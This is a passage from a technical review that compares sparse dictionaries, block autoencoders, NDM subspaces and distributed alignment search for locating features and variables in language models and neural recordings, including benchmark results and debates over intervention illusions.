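Fel and colleagues suspect that their methods would not suit language or video, where features may have a hierarchical or temporal structure that blocks do not capture. Dalili and Mahdavi's results suggest that blocks can still be useful for language.

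### Dividing the whole space

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) looks for subspaces without using a sparse code. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), rotates the activation space and divides the new axes into groups, each of which spans a subspace. Every activation vector has a component in every subspace. The subspaces are orthogonal and together fill the space, so there are never more columns than dimensions. NDM uses only the activations, whereas distributed alignment search, a related method, also needs a named variable.

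NDM chooses the rotation that minimises the average distance from each response to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. Suppose a network represents the weekday in one plane and the month in another, with a little noise. If the rotation separates these planes correctly, the responses form 7 clusters in one and 12 in the other. A plane that mixes the two variables can have up to 84 clusters, so the nearest neighbour is typically further away.

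NDM allows superposition within a subspace. Huang and Hahn argue that mutually exclusive features, such as the possible values of "the previous word", can share dimensions. They trained a toy autoencoder with 12 dimensions on two groups of 20 features, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The autoencoder placed the groups in orthogonal subspaces and gave the features within each group overlapping directions. NDM recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly from the activations. Huang and Hahn suggest that mutual exclusion may be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity. This experiment can't separate the two, because the features were also sparse, each active on fewer than 4% of the inputs.

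This arrangement combines the two original models. It has a modest number of orthogonal subspaces, each with a value on every input, like the subspaces for task variables. Each subspace contains an overcomplete dictionary for the values that its variable can take.

Huang and Hahn tested NDM on GPT-2 using five pieces of information whose location in the network was roughly known, such as the previous word or the position of the subject. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another prompt and measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 (equal across all subspaces) to 1 (all in one subspace). NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from grouped autoencoder latents and 0.21 for random ones. NDM's score is probably inflated, because it comes from the settings that did best on these same tests. Before correcting for subspace size, the grouped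 latents had the more concentrated effect on two of the five tests.

Many of the subspaces are nevertheless easy to interpret. In one layer, four separate subspaces carry, respectively, the current word, the previous word, the position in the text and the topic. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, replacing the contents of one subspace affected whether the model used a fact from its training, and replacing those of another affected whether it used a conflicting claim in the prompt.

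NDM and the block autoencoders require different choices in advance.

| Method | Number of blocks | Width of blocks | Active on one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| dPCA | One for each part of the activity | A few directions, chosen by the analyst | All |
| Sparse autoencoder | More than m, chosen by the analyst | 1 | Few |
| SASA and the methods of Fel and colleagues | Chosen by the analyst | One maximum for all blocks | Few |
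| NDM | Falls as subspaces merge | Starts equal and grows by merging, with a total of m | All |

NDM merges two subspaces if their mutual information remains above a threshold, so the threshold and the subspaces' starting size determine how finely it can divide the space. Huang and Hahn started from subspaces with at least 32 dimensions, which allows at most 24 subspaces in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. With that minimum, a two-dimensional weekday feature could not have had its own subspace.

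### Always-on and rare features in one network

Some latents in sparse autoencoders are active on 10–50% of the words in a text, although the method is meant to find rare features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense latents are an artefact of training. They removed the subspace that the dense latents span from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B. A new autoencoder trained on what was left had hardly any dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents did not have this effect.

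So the activations contain something that produces dense latents, but it could be variance that the model never uses. Stronger evidence that the model uses it comes from a pair of latents whose activity closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next word. Removing their direction made the model's predictions more certain. Other dense latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, or part of speech.

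Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Dorrell shows that the dictionary-learning objective itself can produce such pairs when data vary along a line, because nonnegative activations need one latent for each sign. In the block model, each pair is a single one-dimensional block whose coordinate can be positive or negative. The number of dense latents therefore overstates the number of dense features.

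Other latents in the same autoencoders are active on less than 1% of words. One layer can therefore have some features that fit each picture, although the latents called "dense" vary widely in how often they are active. A latent for words beginning with M that is active 15% of the time is still off on most inputs, whereas a variable such as position has a value on every word.

The methods for learning blocks don't allow for this range, because every block faces the same sparsity rule. Fel and colleagues derive the ideal penalty for activating a block as

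λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π),

where σ² is the noise variance, π is the probability that the block is active and V is the volume in which its coordinates can lie. They use one π for all blocks. If each block had its own, the penalty would be large for rare blocks and negative for those that are almost always active. A single rule is therefore wrong for at least some of the features in a network that has both kinds.

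Some dense latents don't fit the block model. Sun and colleagues found pairs of them that seem to represent whatever the current text is about, such as a casino's history and its search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare and a press conference in another. They steered the model along these directions, and a second language model judged which topic the resulting text was closer to. For the 11 clearest pairs, the second model could not decide in 2–5% of cases when it was given examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. A fixed label can't describe a direction if its meaning changes from text to text.

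### Factors that are active part of the time

Sparse component analysis, a neuroscience method developed by Zimnik and colleagues, also lies between the two models. Each of its factors is active only part of the time, but the factors must be orthogonal, so they are sparse without being overcomplete.

Sparsity in time can separate factors that variance alone can't. Suppose a population responds along u while an animal prepares a movement and along v while it moves, with equal variance. PCA could equally well return u + v and u − v, which are both active throughout. When these are scaled to length 1, their activations total about 1.41 at every moment, compared with 1 for u and v, so a penalty on total activation favors u and v. *Using transient, effector-specific neural responses to gate decoding for brain–computer interfaces* describes a related procedure for recordings from human motor cortex.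 The procedure reduces 176 or 192 channels to 20 factors, then rotates the average responses to isolate brief signals at the start and end of a grasp.

*Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* applies sparse component analysis to test whether the motor cortex builds movements from reusable parts. If it does, many factors should be inactive at any given moment, but the same factors should return in different conditions. Earlier in the study, the researchers compared subspaces they had chosen in advance. The subspaces for slow increases and decreases reappeared in turn during a slow, 0.25 Hz sine wave. During a chirp, a wave whose frequency changes, the subspaces for 1, 2 and 3 Hz waves reappeared instead.

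The study's hypothesis is that factors become active in groups, or blocks, that are present in some conditions and absent in others. A block might be active only for fast waves, for example. dPCA can miss this structure because it assigns activity to named variables, not to the periods when a group of factors is active. The structure is sparse over moments and conditions in a small set of movements, but this is much weaker than having only a few of many thousands of features active on any one input.

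### Is the block model too flexible?

Without limits on the number and width of the blocks, the model can fit any data. For example, a single always-active block with m columns reproduces every response exactly. The model therefore gains no support from having both pictures as special cases.

A restricted version does make predictions. If the weekday is one two-dimensional feature, the latents for the seven days should lie close to a plane, whereas seven unrelated features could point in seven independent directions. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how many dimensions capture at least 80% of the variance within groups of similar latents. The median group had 1.67 times as many latents as dimensions in Mistral 7B and 2.18 times as many in GPT-2. These ratios are not very far above chance. Subtracting the average from latents that shared only one common direction would leave a ratio of about 1.25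 to 1.5. So the weekday plane may be much clearer than the typical case.

The block model also doesn't specify how points are arranged inside a block. A two-column block would fit equally well if the days lay in the plane in random order. In language models, the days form a circle in calendar order, and moving around the circle changes the answers. The block model can represent both findings but doesn't predict them.

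Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend a rival account in which features are one-dimensional. Their theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. In tests on two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. In some hierarchies, a general feature disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned in still larger ones, which would not be expected if features simply kept splitting.

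This is good evidence that many latents are stable, but it doesn't rule out blocks. If a small dictionary divides a circle among 8 latents and a larger one divides it among 16, every old direction is within about 11° of a new one, a cosine of at least 0.98. Matching latents by direction would therefore count the old ones as preserved, even though the larger dictionary divides the circle more finely. Peng and colleagues also prove that the atomic description is the only efficient one, but the proof requires every combination of a certain number of features to occur. Features that exclude each other, such as Monday and Tuesday, violate that condition, and these are the cases in which a block might replace several latents.

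The two accounts imply different outcomes for the weekday latents as a dictionary grows. If the days are separate features, the number of latents should stop at seven, apart from latents for unrelated aspects of each day. If the network represents a continuous position in the week, larger dictionaries should keep adding latents between the days, for phrases such as "late on Sunday", and all of them should lie in the same plane.

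## Supervised subspaces and sparse features tested on the same language models

Most comparisons so far concern how well a description fits a network's activity. A stricter test is to use the description to change one variable inside the network and check whether the output changes as it should. Researchers have run this test on supervised subspaces and sparse dictionaries in the same language models. The subspaces usually come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where a network represents a variable the researcher has named.

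### Fitting a subspace to the effects of interventions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain DAS with a network of two hidden neurons. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and reports whether both are true. The neurons mix the inputs by a rotation of 20°:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

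The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. This happens only when both inputs are 1, which gives a sum of 1.88.

DAS starts with a causal model, a small program that the researcher thinks the network implements. Here the program stores the two inputs as variables V₁ and V₂ and returns "true" if both are true. It also predicts how the answer would change if V₁ took its value from a different input. For example, the answer for the base input (0, 1) is "false". Copying V₁ from the source input (1, 1) makes both variables true, so the answer should change to "true".

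To test whether the first neuron carries V₁, we copy its value from the source. The sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the answer stays "false". It doesn't change because each neuron carries a mixture of the variables. If we undo the 20° rotation, copy the first coordinate from the source and reapply the rotation, the neurons take the values 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer changes as predicted.

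In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns it. Each swap replaces the base response with

ĥ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace. Everything orthogonal to the subspace keeps its base value. Gradient descent adjusts the subspace so that the network gives the program's predicted answer more often, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new input pairs for which the swap has the predicted effect. The researcher has to choose the number of dimensions, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version, Boundless DAS, that learns this too.

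DAS and dPCA both require named variables, but dPCA fits the variance of the average activity, while DAS fits the effects of interventions. They can therefore find completely different dimensions. Suppose a variable has four values. Neuron A responds with +10 to values 1 and 2 and with −10 to values 3 and 4, while neuron B responds with +1 to values 1 and 3 and with −1 to values 2 and 4. If later layers read only neuron B, the leading dPCA component is neuron A, with 99% of the variance, but swapping its activity has no effect on those layers. DAS with one dimension would find neuron B. Similarly, in the networks fitted to mouse recordings, some of the most influential dimensions carried little variance. DAS can't be applied to recordings alone because it needs to set the activity to chosen values repeatedly.

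Perfect DAS accuracy doesn't show what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues trained a network on four objects w, x, y and z to report whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" are both true or both false. DAS located the two equalities with 100% accuracy, and their subspaces could not be split into representations of the individual objects. DAS also scored 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal") in a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another. But that subspace could be split into a representation of each word. The model had stored the two words together and had not yet computed how they were related.

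### A benchmark with named variables

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025. Part of it measures how well different methods locate named variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark and reports on a competition that used it.

The tasks have short answers and a known structure. In the simplest multiple-choice task, a prompt states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and lists four options. One variable is the position of the correct option, and another is the letter the model should output. Swapping in the position "first" from another prompt should make the model answer with the first letter in the current prompt's list. In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the units produce a carry. Swapping a carry into 13 + 25 should change the answer from 38 to 48. A third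 task concerns the country, continent and language of a city, and a successful swap must change one of these without changing the others. The benchmark also includes school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) and the sentences about Mary and John discussed earlier. It covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and tests each model only on tasks it gets right at least 75% of the time.

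A sparse dictionary has no latent labelled "position of the correct option", so the benchmark selects latents with supervision. It learns a yes-or-no mask over the latents from the same kind of input pairs that DAS uses, then copies the activations of the chosen latents from the source to the base. One baseline applies the same procedure to individual neurons, and another copies the whole activation. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

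| Variable and model | DAS | Chosen neurons | Chosen SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the correct option, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
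| Carry in addition, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Carry in addition, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Arad and colleagues report scores for both DAS and SAE latents on 12 combinations of variable and model, and DAS has the higher average in 11. This is unsurprising, since DAS fits a subspace to the variable while the mask selects from fixed directions. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against the dictionaries, because neurons are also fixed directions selected by a mask in the same way, and they average higher than SAE latents in all 12 cases. The latents do better than principal components in ten of the 12, so they aren't a poor set of axes in general.

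A shortage of training examples can't fully explain why the latents trail. The multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, few for a mask over thousands of latents, but the latents also trail on the cities task, which has 100,000. Reconstruction error may contribute. In its best layer, Gemma-2 scores 77 for position when the whole activation is copied and 65 with SAE latents. A mask that selected every latent would copy everything the dictionary can reconstruct, so either the dictionary misses some of the position information or training produced a worse mask than that one.

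The best-layer scores for the answer letter are weak evidence about any method, because simply copying the whole activation scores 100. Presumably, by that layer, the activation at that place in the text contains little besides the answer letter that affects the answer.

The only exception to DAS's lead is the carry variable in Gemma-2, where DAS averages 31 and SAE latents average 32. No method does well on this variable, perhaps because Gemma-2 adds without a separate carry variable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy behind DAS "what-then-where", because the researcher proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. If the network uses a different algorithm, the search should fail. But a low score for DAS doesn't prove that the network uses a different algorithm. In the best layer, chosen neurons score 43 and DAS scores only 35. Any set of neurons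 also spans a subspace, so an ideal search over subspaces of the same size would have done at least as well on the training pairs. DAS must have had too few dimensions, found a poor solution or generalised badly.

### Dictionaries built from labels

The benchmark's dictionaries were trained on broad text, while DAS was trained on the task itself. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) trained dictionaries on both broad text and task data. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three attributes that matter in the model's computation: the name to output, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

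Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary from these labels. They approximate each activation a as

a ≈ mean + u_output + u_repeated + u_order,

with one vector for each value of each attribute. The vector for "Mary" as the output name, for example, is the average activation over all sentences with that output name, minus the overall average. If all combinations are equally frequent, this is the split that dPCA starts from, without the interactions. dPCA would then compress each part into a few directions, whereas Makelov and colleagues keep every vector.

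The result has properties of both models of features. It is sparse, since only three vectors are active on any sentence, and it probably has more vectors than dimensions. Makelov and colleagues mention that one latent for every combination of attributes would require about 100,000 latents, which implies a little over 200 names and therefore more than 400 vectors. An attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between positions in the text, writes to only 64 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. A dictionary can therefore be overcomplete even when its features are named in advance. But having more vectors than dimensions doesn't by itself show superposition, because one can compute an average for any list of labels.

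They then compared sparse autoencoders with this reference in three ways. To test approximation, they replaced the activations of whole groups of heads with reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained. They also replaced the activations with the mean plus the reconstruction error, which should remove the preference. The supervised dictionary and standard autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did well on both measures, but autoencoders trained on OpenWebText, a broad collection of web pages, did not.

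The test of control is closer to the benchmark. To change the output name from John to Mary, one subtracts the vector for John and adds the vector for Mary. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with an activation from a real sentence with the new name. For an autoencoder, a search chooses up to two latents to remove or add that bring the edited activation as close as possible to the real one.

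A dictionary could succeed at this without separating the attributes. If it had one latent for every combination of the three attributes, swapping one latent for another would overwrite all three and still produce the correct word. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes. In such a dictionary, each edit removes 100%. If the three attributes contribute equally along orthogonal directions, editing one of them removes only a third.

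Standard autoencoders did much worse than the supervised dictionary on this test, and allowing more latents per edit hardly helped. TopK autoencoders with three active latents came close to the supervised dictionary, as did gated autoencoders, which compute whether a latent is active separately from its value. Both kinds were trained on the task's own sentences. Standard autoencoders trained on web text did even worse than those trained on the task.

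To test how well latents can be interpreted, Makelov and colleagues compared the sentences that activate a latent with those that fit a description. They combined precision (the share of activating sentences that fit) and recall (the share of fitting sentences that activate the latent) into the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a latent is active exactly when John is the output name and comes first, which happens in half of the sentences with John as the output name. The description "John is the output name" has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, so its F1 score is 0.67. Adding "and comes first" raises it to 1. Many latents scored above 0.8, but the candidate descriptions included combinations like this one, so a latent can score high even if it divides the task differently from the network. The autoencoders matched the supervised dictionary less well when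 the edits had to use the latents with the best descriptions.

These results suggest that broad training data account for some of the dictionaries' poor performance in the benchmark. They don't show how much, because the best autoencoders differed from the worst in both design and training text. Training on the task also reintroduces some supervision, because the task's sentences vary little except in the names and their order, and three active latents match the three attributes that earlier research had found.

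### When a learned subspace misleads

DAS looks for any subspace that produces the predicted output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that DAS can find a subspace that the network doesn't normally use to carry the variable.

Their argument needs only two directions. Let the activation be (x, y). The coordinate x is +1 or −1 depending on the variable, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read y, but it is always zero. Copying x from a source has no effect because nothing reads it, and copying y has no effect because it never differs. Now swap along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, with (−1, 0) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. The projections are −0.71 and 0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 times the diagonal to the base:

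(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Now y is 1, and the output can change as if the variable had changed. The swap has used the variation in x to activate a normally inactive pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small. A direction in the hidden units of one feed-forward layer appeared to carry the order of the names, although earlier research had found that this layer plays a negligible role in the task. Feed-forward layers are vulnerable because many directions in their hidden units have no effect on later layers. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 hidden units feed into 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,304 independent directions of this kind. The problem is less likely in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. DAS can also give correct results. Makelov and colleagues used it to find another direction for name order, then confirmed that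 direction's role with further experiments.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The two-direction example shows why the definition is hard to settle. Rotating the axes by 45° gives new coordinates a and b. The same activations now have a = x/√2 and b = −x/√2, and later layers read the sum of a and b, which is always zero. On this description, a carries the variable and affects the output, but b always cancels its effect. Swapping a alone is the same intervention as the diagonal swap. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation but find it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs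 that cancel exactly.

On either reading, copying the whole activation leaves the output unchanged, so the layer doesn't normally pass the variable on. Comparing a subspace swap with a swap of the whole activation is therefore a useful check, though less so when the whole activation carries several variables that affect the output, as in the task about cities.

More generally, a swap can create a state that the network never enters on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. They found that DAS, edits along the difference between two averages, and sparse autoencoder reconstructions all produced activations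 that depart from the network's own, so the objection applies to dictionaries too.

These departures don't undermine a claim about the output if later layers ignore them, but they can mislead if they activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues trained Boundless DAS with an added penalty on departures from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the departures without lowering accuracy, so at least in that case, the success of DAS didn't depend on their full size.

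Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive map may locate almost any variable, including one that the model lacks. In the competition they report, the only team to enter the part on named variables submitted two nonlinear extensions of DAS. On the cities in Llama-3.1, one extension raised the average from 75 to 84 for the continent, 58 to 70 for the country and 63 to 72 for the language. Gains on the multiple-choice task were smaller, and for the carry the extension scored 53 against 54 for DAS. Because of the risk that Arad and colleagues describe, these results need further controls. The team's more elaborate extension adds its extra layers only during training, so the warning applies to it less strongly if the final map is still a rotation.

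### What named variables can and cannot decide

An advocate of sparse dictionaries could object that the benchmark tests them on the job DAS was designed for. That is a fair explanation of why DAS did better than SAE latents, but not of why neurons also did, since nobody fitted the neuron axes to the named variables. However, the benchmark scores only the effect of the swap, not whether anyone can understand the chosen units. A mask may select a large set of neurons that works well but has no readable description, and readability is one of the main reasons for training a dictionary.

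The objection about training data has more support, since the task-trained dictionaries did much better on the sentences about Mary and John. But a dictionary that needs retraining for every task loses much of its appeal, because people want one dictionary they can use on text they didn't anticipate. If a broad dictionary represents a common variable poorly, that limits anyone who wants to control that variable, whatever the cause.

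Dictionaries may also reveal variables nobody named, an advantage the benchmark can't measure. DAS needs a causal model to start, whereas some latents in the autoencoder trained on the mouse decoder distinguished genetic types of neurons that the decoder had never been trained to predict. Dictionaries have produced useful subspaces too, such as the weekday plane that Engels and colleagues built from grouped latents. That plane changed Mistral's answers in a layer where a directly fitted circle did not, but this is only one favourable case. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

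A dictionary's poor results on known variables are a reasonable but weak reason to trust it less on unknown ones, because the known variables aren't a random sample of what a model represents. Researchers chose them because people find them natural and because they make predictions easy to check. A dictionary might be worse at representing a carry in addition than the topic of a text, or the reverse.

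The two methods can also work in sequence, with a latent suggesting a variable and DAS then testing whether the network uses it. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, with a successful readout near the bottom and claims that require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour near the top. The DAS test needs fresh inputs and a prediction made in advance, because someone who has already seen the texts that most strongly activate the latent can easily invent a variable to fit them.

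A high DAS score doesn't show that the variable has its own axis in the network. Suppose the variable lies along a unit vector v and an unrelated feature lies along a unit vector w, with cosine c between them. If the unrelated feature differs by Δ between source and base, a swap along v shifts the activation by an extra cΔ in that direction. In a benchmark, the two inputs usually come from the same template, so Δ is zero for most unrelated features. When Δ is zero, the swap works perfectly whether v is a dedicated axis or one of thousands of overlapping directions. Swapping between unrelated texts would reveal the interference, as would checking whether activity along v varies in texts where the variable has no value.

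Testing discovery requires a different design. Researchers could train a known variable into a model without telling the analysts what it is, and give some of them a dictionary. The score would depend on whether the analysts identify the variable and how many false candidates they propose. DAS could check each candidate, but only after the analysts had named it.
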